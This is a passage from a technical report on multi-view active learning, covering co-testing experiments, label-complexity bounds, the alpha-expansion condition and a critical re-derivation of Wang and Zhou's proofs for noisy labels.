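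These tests add little to the 2006 results. Random sampling was the only baseline without views, so they can't show whether using views saves more labels than uncertainty sampling or an ordinary committee would. They can't confirm the theorem either, because it concerns how the number of labels grows as the target error rate approaches zero. In the 2008 experiment, the error rates stayed between about 6% and 12%, and over such a narrow range an exponential saving looks much the same as a modest fixed one.

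### Deep networks with several kinds of input

Neural networks now often take several kinds of input, called modalities, at once, such as an image and a text. Modalities look like natural views for co-testing, which trains one classifier on each view, but these networks usually merge them inside a single model.

Eisenhardt, Jeong and Buettner (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark to find out how well active learning works in this setting. They looked at three pitfalls:

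- **Missing modalities:** some examples lack one of the inputs, during training or in later use.
- **Imbalance:** one modality is easier to learn from, so the network leans on it and neglects the other.
- **Interaction:** the information may be present in both modalities, in only one of them, or only in the combination of the two.

They made four artificial datasets to isolate these problems. In the one for imbalance, each example pairs a photograph of an object with a handwritten digit, and either is enough to identify the category. This matches co-testing's assumption of two strong views. In another, the category depends on both the texture in one image and the shape in the other, so neither view is sufficient. If we trained a separate classifier on each view, more labels could not resolve many of their disagreements.

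Eisenhardt and colleagues compared random choice with four ordinary query rules and two designed for data with several modalities, BMMAL and GRACE. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when accuracy rises sooner. With random queries on the photograph-and-digit data, the network scored 8.91 with both inputs, 8.82 with only the digit and 4.23 with only the photograph. It had learned to read the digit and made little use of the photograph. Randomly hiding one input during training raised the photograph's score to 5.10, but no query rule reliably improved on random choice there.

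The experiments also used two real datasets. Food101 has about 100,000 recipes, each with text and an image, in 101 categories. MIMIC-IV contains hospital records, and the network had to use blood tests and heart recordings to predict whether a patient would die within a year. The scores below are for both modalities together and can be compared only within a row. "Best ordinary rule" means the best of the four rules that ignore modalities.

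| Dataset and label budget | Random | Best ordinary rule | BMMAL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101, low | 2.54 | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Food101, middle | 3.23 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.14 |
| Food101, high | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| MIMIC-IV, low | 6.51 | 6.52 | 6.51 | 6.43 |
| MIMIC-IV, middle | 6.58 | 6.59 | 6.55 | 6.45 |
| MIMIC-IV, high | 6.67 | 6.66 | 6.67 | 6.56 |

The multimodal rules had no consistent advantage. On the hospital records, almost no rule beat random choice. On Food101, query rules helped a lot with a small or medium budget, but a rule that ignores modalities did at least as well as the two that consider them. Query rules eased only one pitfall, missing data. When one input was absent from 90% of examples, querying the most uncertain examples raised the score on that input from 1.01 to 5.45 with a high budget.

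These results count against the general idea that several inputs make active learning easier, but they don't test co-testing, because neither BMMAL nor GRACE chooses examples by whether two separate classifiers disagree. Both build on BADGE, a rule that selects a varied set of examples that would change the network a lot. Training a classifier on the photographs alone would at least prevent it from relying on the digit instead, but the benchmark did not include this test. The experiments also merged the modalities in only one way, and each result is an average of three runs.

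In some projects, matching the views is the expensive part. In *Towards Multimodal Active Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) start with unmatched images and texts and pay a person to pair them. Their method chooses items that cover the collection well and whose match is uncertain. On ColorSwap, an image-and-text dataset, it needed up to 40% fewer of these human matches for the same accuracy. Co-testing assumes the views are already matched, so its label savings don't account for the cost of matching them.

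### Views made by altering one input

When an example has only one description, one can make a second by altering the first. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* does this for self-driving cars. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with a laser and produces a cloud of points, and a model draws boxes around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in it. The method runs the same model on a cloud and on its mirror image. Both contain the same objects, so if the number of boxes differs, the model made at least one mistake.

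If the model finds N₀ boxes in the original and N₁ in the mirror image, the score is

|N₀ − N₁| / max(N₀, N₁).

The relative difference in box counts is 0.5 for two boxes against four, but only 0.09 for 20 against 22. The experiment used 3,712 labeled point clouds from KITTI, a public driving dataset, starting with 10% of them and adding another 10% each round. The method needed half as many labeled clouds as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

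The average accuracy gain of about 2.5% over the random baseline came from taking the clouds with the lowest inconsistency scores above zero first. Taking the most inconsistent clouds first, as the idea behind the method would suggest, gave an average accuracy 0.05% below the baseline. A stricter score, which also checked whether the boxes were in the same places, did slightly worse than random too.

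The researchers' explanation is that the score mostly measures how crowded a scene is. Dividing by the number of boxes gives scenes with many objects a low score, so the successful order put crowded scenes first. When they removed the division, the gain disappeared. The learning curves show the best of three runs for each setting, which may make the method look better than it is.

A mirror image is a weak substitute for a second view. It contains the same information as the original, and the same model processes both, so a pedestrian that is hard to recognize in one will usually be hard to recognize in the other. If the model misses the pedestrian in both images, the counts match and the score is zero.

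Halving the number of clouds halves the cost if annotators charge by the cloud. But if they charge by the box, crowded scenes cost more to label, and much of the saving could disappear.

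## When does querying disagreements cut the number of labels exponentially?

An exponential saving in labels grows as the target error rate gets stricter, whereas a method that halves the number of labels saves the same proportion at every error rate. If random labeling takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reach error rate ε, going from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels. If another method takes a number proportional to log(1/ε), the same improvement takes only 1.5 times as many.

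A method's label complexity, which many papers call sample complexity, is the number of labels it must request to reach error rate ε with probability 1 − δ. In 2008, Wang and Zhou proved the first bound on the label complexity of multi-view active learning. Under certain conditions, it grows roughly in proportion to log(1/ε). The proof is for the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class classifies every example correctly, so it doesn't cover noisy labels. The result's value depends on those conditions and on how well a learner could do with one view.

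### Thresholds and circles

The simplest exponential reduction in labels needs only one view. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta considers a learner finding a threshold on a line, where points to the left of the threshold are negative and points to the right are positive. Labeling about 1/ε random points is enough to reach an error rate of ε. The learner can instead collect about 1/ε unlabeled points, sort them and run a binary search. It requests the label of the middle point, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. This takes 10 labels for a thousand points and 20 for a million.

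Binary search can fail when the points lie on a circle and the classifiers are straight lines that cut across it. Suppose we want an error rate below 1%, and the target is one of 100 classifiers, each labeling a different 1% slice of the circle negative and the rest positive. A positive label rules out only the slice containing that point. To find the right slice with probability 1/2, the learner has to test about half of the slices, whatever its query rule. In general, reaching an error rate of ε on such targets takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, as it does when the learner picks points at random.

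Other targets on the same circle are easy to learn. If a quarter of the circle is negative, it takes about four random labels to find a negative point, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the negative arc.

*The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, pointed out that the usual lower bounds count the labels a learner needs both to find a good classifier and to prove that it is good. Finding one can take far fewer. On the circle, the learner can assume that every point is positive until a random query turns up a negative one. If there is no negative arc, this assumption is already right, although proving it would take about 1/ε labels. If the negative arc has probability w, the learner finds it after about 1/w queries and then runs the two binary searches. Since w is fixed for a given target, the total number of labels grows only with log(1/ε)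 as ε approaches zero.

They proved that for any class with a finite VC dimension, some active learner eventually needs fewer labels than random labeling, by a factor that keeps growing. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the classifiers can assign every combination of labels. It is 1 for these thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane. The factor is not always exponential, but the exceptions they found were somewhat contrived.

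This weakens the contrast between 1/ε labels with one view and log(1/ε) labels with two. However, the savings may appear only at very small error rates. If the negative arc's width w is only slightly greater than ε, then 1/w is nearly 1/ε and the learner saves almost nothing at that error rate.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measured the worst case with a quantity they call the star number. It is the size of the largest set of points for which, starting from one classifier, the label of any single point can be changed by switching to another classifier in the class, without changing the labels of the other points. The star number is 2 for thresholds, because a threshold between two points can move past either one without changing the label of the other. It has no limit for linear classifiers on points around a circle, because a line can separate any single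 point from the rest. Hanneke and Yang note that most classes of interest seem to be like the circle, with essentially no saving in the worst case. A guarantee of exponential savings for such classes therefore has to assume something about the data or the target.

### Two kinds of disagreement

CAL, an algorithm named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, requests the label of a random point in the region of disagreement, which contains every point that at least two hypotheses in the version space label differently. It then removes the hypotheses that mislabeled the point and repeats with the smaller region.

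The disagreement coefficient measures how large this region can be when all the remaining hypotheses are nearly right:

θ = sup over r > ε of Pr(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r.

Here h\* is the correct hypothesis, B(h\*, r) is the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction r of examples, and DIS is the region of disagreement of that set. For thresholds, the hypotheses in B(h\*, r) disagree only about points within r of the correct threshold. That region has probability 2r, so θ is 2. On the circle, suppose every point is positive. Each hypothesis in B(h\*, r) can have a negative slice anywhere, so together they disagree about the whole circle, and θ is 1/ε.

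*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern in general terms. If there are n alternatives to the target, and each differs from it on a separate region of probability 1/n, the disagreement coefficient is n.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives a bound for a single distribution under which CAL needs roughly θV ln(1/ε) labels, where V is the VC dimension. The saving is therefore exponential when θ is constant, but the bound does not guarantee any saving when θ is near 1/ε.

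CAL queries points on which some of the hypotheses that fit the labels disagree, whereas co-testing queries points on which the classifiers trained on each view disagree. In the realizable case, the version space always contains the correct hypothesis, so every remaining hypothesis is right about any point outside CAL's region of disagreement. Two trained classifiers, however, can agree on a wrong label. In Muslea's department with five ranks, both classifiers wrongly accepted every post-doc. The correct threshold was still in each view's version space, so the post-docs were still in the region of disagreement and CAL could have queried them.

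Every contention point lies in the region of disagreement of at least one view, because at least one view's classifier is wrong there and its version space also contains the correct rule. But a point in a region of disagreement need not be a contention point, so there are fewer contention points, and co-testing can skip much of what CAL would query. To do so safely, it needs some other assurance about errors the views share.

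### Alpha-expansion

Wang and Zhou adapted that assurance from a theory of co-training. In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang looked for a weaker condition than independence between the views. They considered only positive examples, and classifiers that either confidently label an example positive or abstain. The confident labels are always correct.

Let S₁ be the set of positive examples on which the first view's classifier is confident, and S₂ the same for the second view. The positive examples are α-expanding if, for all such sets,

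Pr(S₁ ⊕ S₂) ≥ α · min[ Pr(S₁ ∧ S₂), Pr(not S₁ ∧ not S₂) ].

The left side is the probability that exactly one classifier is confident. Co-training makes progress on these examples because the confident classifier can supply a label for the other. The right side is a fraction of the probability that both classifiers are confident or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller. So until the classifiers are confident about everything, there must be a reasonable supply of examples that co-training can use.

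Independent views meet this condition with α = 2. If S₁ has probability a and S₂ has probability b, the left side is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which is always at least twice the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b).

Wang and Zhou made two changes. They applied the condition to all examples, positive and negative, and they redefined S₁ and S₂ as the examples that each view's classifier labels correctly. With two categories, S₁ ⊕ S₂ is then the set of contention points, and "not S₁ ∧ not S₂" is the set of shared errors. Once both classifiers are fairly accurate, shared errors are much rarer than examples that both get right, and the condition becomes

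probability of disagreement ≥ α × probability of shared error.

Taken literally, the new definition is too strong. If both classifiers label everything positive, they never disagree, but they are both wrong on every negative example. The condition therefore fails for any α above zero whenever both categories occur and the learner is allowed to label everything positive. The original definition avoided this problem by leaving out negative examples. The 2008 proof applies the condition only to classifiers that are each wrong on at most a fraction α/16 of examples. That excludes the all-positive classifiers unless negative examples are very rare, so we can read the condition as a requirement on accurate pairs only.

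Balcan and colleagues illustrate what expansion requires with a simple case. In each view, the examples fall into clusters of equal probability, and a classifier gives every example in a cluster the same label. Each cluster in one view occurs together with only three clusters in the other. We can draw this as a graph that links each pair of clusters that occur together, and we suppose all links are equally common.

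If each classifier mislabels one cluster and the two clusters are linked, five links touch a mislabeled cluster. One of them is a shared error and the other four are contention points, so disagreement is four times as common as shared error. But if three clusters of theory courses in the page view occur only with three clusters of theory links in the other view, and both classifiers mislabel all of these clusters, nine links are shared errors and there are no contention points. The data expand only if every group of clusters that the classifiers could get wrong together has links to clusters outside the group. Muslea observed that course pages and their links fall into the same clumps, so these data may not expand.

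The data can also expand very slowly. In another example from Balcan and colleagues, the second view is a copy of the first with one of its d features redrawn at random, and they can guarantee only an α on the order of 1/d.

### How the proof works

Wang and Zhou's Theorem 1 is about naive co-testing in batches. A person labels m random examples, and then m random contention points in each of s further rounds. If the two final classifiers disagree about an example, the prediction is a random guess.

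Let D be the probability that the classifiers disagree, J the probability of a shared error, and U = D + J the probability that at least one is wrong. The final error rate is J + D/2, which is at most U, so bringing U down to ε is enough.

The first batch is large enough that, with high probability, each classifier is wrong on at most α/16 of all examples, so U starts at α/8 or less. A batch of contention points is also large enough that, with high probability, each retrained classifier is wrong on at most α/16 of the area of disagreement.

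| Before the round | Probability | Possible errors after the round | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 − D − J | αD/8 | assumption about retraining |
| Disagreement | D | αD/8 | the new labels |
| Both wrong | J | J | no labels from this area |

The total is at most αD/4 + J. Dividing by the old value of U gives

new U / old U ≤ (αD/4 + J) / (D + J).

For a given D, the right side is largest when J is as large as possible, and expansion limits J to D/α. Substituting this value gives the factor by which U shrinks in every round, even in the worst case:

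C = (α/4 + 1/α) / (1 + 1/α).

If α is 1, C is 0.625. Suppose that D and J are both 3%, so U is 6%. After one round, U is at most 0.75% + 3% = 3.75%. The new classifiers must satisfy the expansion condition, so at most half of this can be shared error. J has therefore fallen from 3% to 1.875% or less, although nobody labeled a shared error. As in the faculty example, correcting one view turned shared errors into contention points. In the proof, the expansion condition guarantees this.

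The saving is exponential because every round uses about the same number of labels and multiplies U by C or less. The number of labels stays about the same because each batch only has to reach a fixed error rate, α/16, within the current area of disagreement. Binary search is similar, with one label per round and a factor of one half.

In the first row of the table, the proof assumes that retraining does limited harm. Wang and Zhou's Eq. 2 states that, for each retrained classifier, the examples it gets wrong that both classifiers previously had right make up at most a fraction αD/16 of all examples. With α = 1 and D = 1%, that is one example in 1,600. The labels don't guarantee this limit, because the first batch only keeps each classifier's overall error rate below one in 16, and all later labels come from contention points. Wang and Zhou justify the assumption by noting that the labels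 are correct and that learners tend to improve with more of them. The 2010 follow-up makes a similar assumption, which it calls the non-degradation condition.

### The bound in numbers

U starts at α/8 or less and has to reach ε, so the number of rounds after the first batch is

s = log(α/8ε) / log(1/C), rounded up.

Each of the s + 1 batches contains

m = (16/α) · (4V log(16/α) + 2 log(8(s + 1)/δ)) labels.

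For comparison, Wang and Zhou use a standard bound for random labeling, (1/ε) · (4V log(1/ε) + 2 log(2/δ)). The table gives both bounds for a VC dimension of 10 and a 95% chance of success, using natural logarithms.

| Target error rate | Random labeling | Co-testing, α = 1 | Co-testing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,000 | 14,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.1% | 284,000 | 24,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 0.01% | 3,758,000 | 34,000 | 1,911,000 |

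With α = 1, each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds only about 10,000 labels to the bound for co-testing. This bound drops below the one for random labeling at an error rate of about 1.5%, and is about a twelfth as large at 0.1%.

With α = 0.1, co-testing has the worse bound unless the target error rate is below about 0.02%, because U shrinks by only 9% per round and each batch contains about 35,000 labels instead of 2,000. When α is small, halving it roughly doubles both the batch size and the number of batches, so the total number of labels roughly quadruples. "Exponential" describes how the bound changes with ε, and a small α can outweigh that advantage at any error rate a project is likely to aim for.

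These are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer labels in practice. With α = 1, the first batch alone is larger than the whole course-page collection, and Wang and Zhou's experiment on that collection used 136 labels. The theorem is better evidence about what makes co-testing efficient than about how many labels it needs.

### The cost in unlabeled examples

As the classifiers improve, contention points become rarer, so the learner has to search through more unlabeled examples to find each one. If α = 1, the target is 0.1%, and U falls exactly as fast as the bound guarantees, then U is about 0.11% before the last batch, and at least half of that is disagreement. Finding 2,000 contention points then takes between 1.8 and 3.5 million unlabeled examples. All the batches of contention points together take between 4.7 and 9.4 million.

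Random labeling would use 284,000 labeled examples under its bound. Co-testing uses far fewer labels but many more examples, and the number of examples still grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. This works well for web pages, which a program can collect by the million. It doesn't help a hospital with records of only 5,000 patients, because a disagreement rate of 0.1% would give it about five contention points to query.

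Learners with one view can also use more unlabeled examples to reduce the number of labels they need. Dasgupta adds a second kind of point to the circle, which appears with a small probability τ. These rare points are placed so that any line that cuts off a small slice of the ordinary points splits the rare ones in half. A binary search on the rare points shows roughly where the slice is, and a second search finds its ends. The learner then needs only about log(1/ε) labels, but must look through about 1/τ unlabeled examples to find the rare points.

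Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proved a much more general result for classifiers that divide a space of n features with a flat boundary. If examples can occur in every part of the space and no flat surface contains a positive share of them, then with an unlimited pool, on the order of n log³n · log(n/(εδ)) labels are enough for every target. The circle doesn't meet the first condition, because all of its points lie on one curve.

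So an exponential saving does not require two views, but a learner with a single view may need an enormous pool. Sharma cites a lower bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 for normally distributed data. It implies that, for some targets, a learner that uses so few labels needs a pool that grows exponentially with 1/ε. Sharma also describes a family of 2ᵐ possible rules for checking steps of machine reasoning. An expert has to judge only m steps to identify the right rule, but the pool has to contain on the order of 2ᵐ steps. For m = 20, the expert judges 20 steps from a pool of about a million. Under Wang and Zhou's assumptions, co-testing does not need an exponentially large pool.

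### When the data do not expand

Wang and Zhou's Theorem 2 covers data that are not α-expanding for any fixed α. The ratio of disagreement to shared error can then come arbitrarily close to zero, so a round may correct almost nothing. The theorem has the learner stop once D falls below a chosen value, ε_c. If D₀ and J₀ are the starting values and Jᵢ is the probability of a shared error at the end, the error rate has fallen by more than

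(J₀ − Jᵢ) + ½(D₀ − ε_c).

The combined classifier's error rate is J + D/2, and subtracting its final value from its initial value gives this result. Wang and Zhou conclude that co-testing can't reach arbitrarily high accuracy without expansion. The formula doesn't prove that, since it gives only a minimum improvement. Expansion is a condition on every pair of accurate classifiers, and the learner may never arrive at a pair that violates it. Balcan and colleagues make the same point about co-training.

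The more practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate the first term without labels for examples on which the classifiers agree. Suppose that D starts at 4% and the learner stops when it falls below 1%. If J is 0.1% throughout, the error rate falls from 2.1% to less than 0.6%. If J is 8% throughout, the error rate falls from 10% to between 8% and 8.5%. The two cases could have the same number of contention points as each other in every round.

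## What is left of the guarantee when labels are noisy or retraining does harm?

The 2008 theorem assumes that every label is correct and that retraining on contention points does almost no harm elsewhere. Wang and Zhou dropped the first assumption in their 2010 follow-up, *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, and then tried to drop the second. Their proofs show that co-testing needs only about log(1/ε) labels when the noise is the milder of two kinds and retraining does no harm. They concluded more broadly that about log(1/ε) labels are enough however heavy the noise is, and that about 1/ε are enough if retraining can do harm.

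Searches by title found no correction, later version or published comment on these proofs. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, cite the 2008 paper but not the 2010 one, and don't explain why. The objections below are therefore this report's own reading and have no published source, but a reader can derive each one from the formulas.

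### Bounded and unbounded noise

Suppose each example is a number x between 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability that its label is positive. The best possible classifier predicts positive wherever η(x) is at least 1/2. Even this classifier makes mistakes, so the theory measures excess error, which is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. From here on, ε is the target for excess error.

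With bounded noise, η(x) stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. For example, it could be 0.2 to the left of a threshold and 0.8 to the right. One label in five is then wrong, but the majority of seven labels from just to one side of the threshold is right 97% of the time.

With unbounded noise, η(x) can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, typically because it rises gradually through 1/2 at the threshold. Labels near the threshold are then almost random. Where η(x) is 0.51, a majority vote needs about 6,800 labels to identify the more likely label 95% of the time. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, argue that a gradual crossing is the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring x blur any sharp jump.

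Tsybakov's noise condition, named after a statistician, limits how many examples can be nearly coin tosses:

Pr(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C₀ t^λ, for every t between 0 and 1/2.

The larger the exponent λ, the rarer examples with η(x) near 1/2 are. If η(x) crosses 1/2 in a straight line, λ is 1, and bounded noise corresponds to an infinite λ. With two views, the condition applies to each view separately, and η is the probability of a positive label given that view alone.

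### What a single view can achieve

Binary search still works under bounded noise if the learner never treats a label as certain. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, describe a version that starts by treating every threshold as equally likely and queries the midpoint, 0.5. If labels are right 80% of the time and this one is positive, the threshold is probably to the left. The learner multiplies the probability of every threshold on the left by 1.6 and of those on the right by 0.4. It then queries the new median, 0.3125, and repeats the update. For a close variant, a proven bound gives 101 labels for an excess error of 1% and 145 for 0.1%, so the saving in labels is still exponential.

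Unbounded noise rules this out for a single view, because the labels carry less information as the search approaches the threshold. Castro and Nowak proved that, in the worst case, any active learner needs on the order of ε^(−2/(1+λ)) labels to find the threshold. The table shows how many times more labels a learner needs when the target goes from 1% to 0.1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Random labels | Best single-view active learner |
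|---|---|---|
| λ = 1/2 | 46 times as many | 22 times as many |
| λ = 1 | 32 times as many | 10 times as many |
| λ = 3 | 18 times as many | 3 times as many |
| Bounded | 10 times as many | a fixed number of extra labels |

Choosing queries therefore still reduces the number of labels needed under unbounded noise, though not exponentially. Hanneke and Yang also found that, for every class with a finite VC dimension, active learning under Tsybakov noise always needs fewer labels in the worst case than labeling randomly chosen examples. But *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that this advantage can vanish under a version of the noise condition that allows several equally good best classifiers, for instance because both labels are equally likely for some examples. Wang and Zhou's version excludes such examples, since the right side of its inequality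 goes to zero with t.

### The 2010 theorem

Wang and Zhou claim that two views restore the exponential saving even under unbounded noise. They first assume that the best classifier is the same in both views, and write S* for the set of examples it labels positive. The expansion condition now compares the classifiers with S* instead of with the labels, and requires the probability that they disagree to be at least α times the probability that both contradict S*. As in 2008, this can only be required of fairly accurate pairs of classifiers.

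The learner requests labels in batches, as in the 2008 work. Because the labels are noisy, there may be no classifier that fits them all, so each view uses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The learner then outputs two combined classifiers, h₊ and h₋. h₊ predicts positive only if both views do, and h₋ predicts negative only if both views do. They differ only on contention points, which h₊ labels negative and h₋ labels positive.

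Theorem 1 states that, with probability 1 − δ, at least one of the two has an excess error of at most ε after

s = 2 log(1/8ε) / log(1/C₂) rounds, rounded up, where C₂ = (5α + 8)/(6α + 8).

Each batch contains

m = (256^k C / C₁²) · (V + log(16(s + 1)/δ)) labels,

where V is the VC dimension, k = (1 + λ)/λ, C is an unspecified constant, and C₁ = 2C₀^(−1/λ) λ(λ + 1)^(−1−1/λ). With α = 1, s is 69 for an excess error of 1% and 131 for 0.1%. The batch size hardly depends on ε, so the total grows roughly with log(1/ε). The formula is useful only for such comparisons, since 256^k alone is 256 under bounded noise and 65,536 when λ is 1.

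The theorem doesn't identify which of the two classifiers is the good one. To identify it, Wang and Zhou add the β-condition, which requires the shares of positive and negative labels among the contention points to differ by at least β. A sample of 2 log(4/δ)/β² contention points is then enough to determine which label is more common. For a 60–40 split and 95% confidence, that takes 220 labels. If most contention points are negative, h₊ is better, and if most are positive, h₋ is. The paper's proof mistakenly swaps these two cases, but this doesn't affect the label count. When the two shares are nearly equal, so are the two error rates, and either classifier can be used.

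### When retraining does harm

The theorem also needs the non-degradation condition, under which retraining must not make a classifier contradict S* more often within the region where the two views agreed. The 2008 version allowed a little harm on examples that both classifiers had right. The 2010 version allows no net increase in mistakes in the region, so corrected mistakes must offset any new ones.

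Wang and Zhou illustrate the condition with the kind of clusters that Balcan and colleagues used for expansion. Each cluster is linked to three clusters of the same class in the other view. The learner gives each cluster the majority label among its labeled examples. Wang and Zhou consider it evident that retraining does no harm, because a label in one cluster never affects another cluster in the same view.

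That leaves out harm within a cluster. Suppose page cluster A occurs with link clusters X, Y and Z, and that labels are positive 30% of the time for A with X, and 90% of the time for A with Y or Z. Suppose X also occurs with two other page clusters, and those pairs are also positive 90% of the time. If all the pairs are equally common, A and X are each positive 70% of the time, so the best page classifier labels A positive and the best link classifier labels X positive.

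If the link classifier wrongly labels X negative while everything else is right, the contention points are the examples in X, and labeling them corrects X. But every new label in page cluster A comes from its overlap with X, where 70% of labels are negative. If A had 7 positive and 3 negative labels and receives 9 positive and 21 negative ones, the page classifier switches A to negative and becomes wrong about the examples A shares with Y and Z, which both views had right. This happens because the contention points are not a fair sample of A. It can't happen with correct labels, because every label in a positive cluster is then positive. With noisy labels, avoiding it in this example requires the noise to be the same for every pair of clusters, and enough labels to make a wrong majority unlikely.

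### Views with different best classifiers

When labels are noisy, the best classifier for one view may contradict the best one for the other. In that case, Wang and Zhou replace S* with the set of examples that both classifiers label positive. They guarantee an error rate within ε of that of the rule that labels only those examples positive.

The combined rule can be a poor target. Suppose each of two views independently contains a sign in 40% of examples, and an example is positive if either sign is present. Each view's best classifier predicts positive when its own sign is present, and is wrong 24% of the time. The combined rule predicts positive only when both signs are present, and is wrong 48% of the time, which is worse than labeling everything positive (36%).

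The proof also wrongly treats it as obvious that the combined rule is never better than either view's best classifier. If an example is positive only when both signs are present, and each sign occurs independently 60% of the time, each view alone is wrong on 24% of examples and the combined rule on none. So the argument that the target is no harder to reach than a single view's best classifier fails in general.

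A corollary covers views whose best classifiers disagree on at most ε/2 of examples, where ε is the target error. If they disagree on 2% of web pages, the corollary applies only to target errors of 4% or more. An exponential saving must hold as ε approaches zero, so for any given data the corollary provides one only if the two best classifiers are practically identical.

### First check: the noise among contention points

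The batch size m depends on the noise through C₀. Every batch after the first comes only from the contention points, so the proof requires the noise condition to hold within that region, Q. Examples with nearly random labels have a probability of at most C₀t^λ overall. If they all lie in Q, their share of it can be as high as C₀t^λ/Pr(Q), where Pr(Q) is the probability of Q. The condition still holds in Q, but with the constant C₀/Pr(Q), which grows as Q shrinks.

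The full proof derives this constant and then assumes, "without loss of generality", that one finite constant works for every round. This assumption does restrict the result. The published conference version only sketches the proof and omits this step.

It is easy to redo the count without the assumption. C₁ is proportional to C₀^(−1/λ), so m is proportional to C₀^(2/λ). Replacing C₀ with C₀/Pr(Q) multiplies the batch size by

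Pr(Q)^(−2/λ).

| Contention points, as a share of all examples | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Bounded noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1 |

This growth can occur with the straight-line crossing. If the remaining contention points all lie next to the threshold, the label probabilities in a region one tenth as wide are one tenth as far from 1/2. The learner then needs 100 times as many labels to tell which side of the threshold they came from, as in the column for λ = 1.

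The last batch now dominates the total. Misplacing the threshold by a small distance w adds excess error proportional to w², because each mistake near the threshold adds little error. An excess error of ε therefore allows w to be about √ε, and the size of the last batch is proportional to 1/w², or 1/ε. For other values of λ, the same steps give ε^(−2/(1+λ)). This is the single-view rate, so without the extra assumption the proof gives no better rate for two views than for one. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) quotes an upper bound by Hanneke for single-view learners with the same exponent, multiplied by the disagreement coefficient and logarithmic factors.

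This doesn't rule out doing better with two views. When a page's text is ambiguous, its links may still make the label clear. But Wang and Zhou's learner trains both views only on a person's noisy labels and can't use that advantage.

### Second check: the cost of preventing harm

Wang and Zhou avoid the non-degradation condition by having the learner also request labels in the agreement region. In round i, it requests m labels for contention points and (2^i − 1)m labels for random examples on which the views agree. The second number equals the number of labels requested in all earlier rounds combined. They give the total number of labels over all rounds as roughly proportional to 1/ε.

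Round i uses 2^i · m labels, so the total is (2^(s+1) − 1)m. With α = 1 and a target of ε = 0.01, the paper's formula gives s = 69, or about 10²¹ batches of m labels, even though 1/ε is only 100. Labeling at random would take far fewer labels, since the bound the paper uses for noisy random labels grows only as 1/ε².

Doubling the labels every round gives a total number of labels proportional to 1/ε only if every round also halves the error. The error reduction guaranteed by the proof is 3.6% per round when α is 1, and below 9% for any α. The total therefore grows as (1/ε)^18.7 when α is 1, and faster than (1/ε)^7.6 for any α.

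Another step in the proof is the inference that the retrained classifier is no worse in the agreement region because its training sample is larger. More labels on randomly drawn examples lower the error rate that theory can guarantee, but a classifier that was already better than its guarantee can still get worse when retrained.

### What survives

The logarithmic rate under bounded noise doesn't have to depend on the 2010 proof, which has another weakness. It shows that h₊ or h₋ improves in each round, but doesn't rule out that the other gets worse. The sum of the two views' errors is simpler to track. Let D again be the probability of disagreement, and let J now be the probability that both classifiers contradict S*. The two views' errors against S* add up to D + 2J, as they did without noise.

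After a batch of contention points, the proof has each classifier wrong on at most 1/16 of the old contention region. By the non-degradation condition, each is wrong on at most J elsewhere. The new sum is therefore at most D/8 + 2J. Expansion limits J to D/α, so the sum shrinks in every round by a factor of at least

(D/8 + 2J) / (D + 2J) ≤ (α + 16) / (8α + 16).

For α = 1, the factor is 17/24, or about 0.71. If D and J are both 2%, the sum falls from 6% to at most 4.25%. It takes 8 rounds, instead of 69, to fall from the proof's initial value of 1/8 to 1%. Neither h₊ nor h₋ can contradict S* more often than the two views do in total, so both end up within the target and the β-condition is unnecessary. Co-testing therefore keeps its exponential saving if there is bounded noise, a common best classifier, expansion and non-degradation.

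The same calculation gives a lower count for the learner that also labels agreed examples, but the count is still too high. With α = 1, a target of 1% takes 511 batches and a target of 0.1% takes 65,535, so the total grows about as fast as 1/ε². It grows no faster than 1/ε only if α is at least 8/3 and the extra labels prevent harm. Even 1/ε would be no better than what random labeling achieves for a threshold under bounded noise.

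The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the non-degradation condition. Labels for contention points can't show whether that condition holds, but a small number of labels from the agreement region can. Retraining changes a classifier's error there only through examples whose predicted label changed. With two categories, each such example was either wrong before and right now, or the reverse, so a person can label a random sample of them. If the labels support the new prediction 70% of the time, the formula that Wang and Zhou use for the β-condition gives 55 labels for 95% confidence that retraining helped. In the cluster example, the page classifier's changes outside the contention region are all on examples that A shares with Y or Z. Nine in ten labels would contradict the new prediction there, so even a handful would reveal the harm.

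This check covers only predictions that changed, so it misses cases where both classifiers make the same error before and after retraining. Finding those errors requires labels for examples on which the views agreed both times.

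## Can the learner label some examples itself and leave the rest to people?

Co-testing searches the whole pool for contention points but trains only on the examples that a person has labeled. In the course-page experiment, more than 700 pages therefore contributed nothing to the final classifiers. Co-training instead relies on labels that the learner assigns itself. In a combined method, the learner can label examples on which a classifier is confident, while a person labels contention points.

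### Co-EM and Co-EMT

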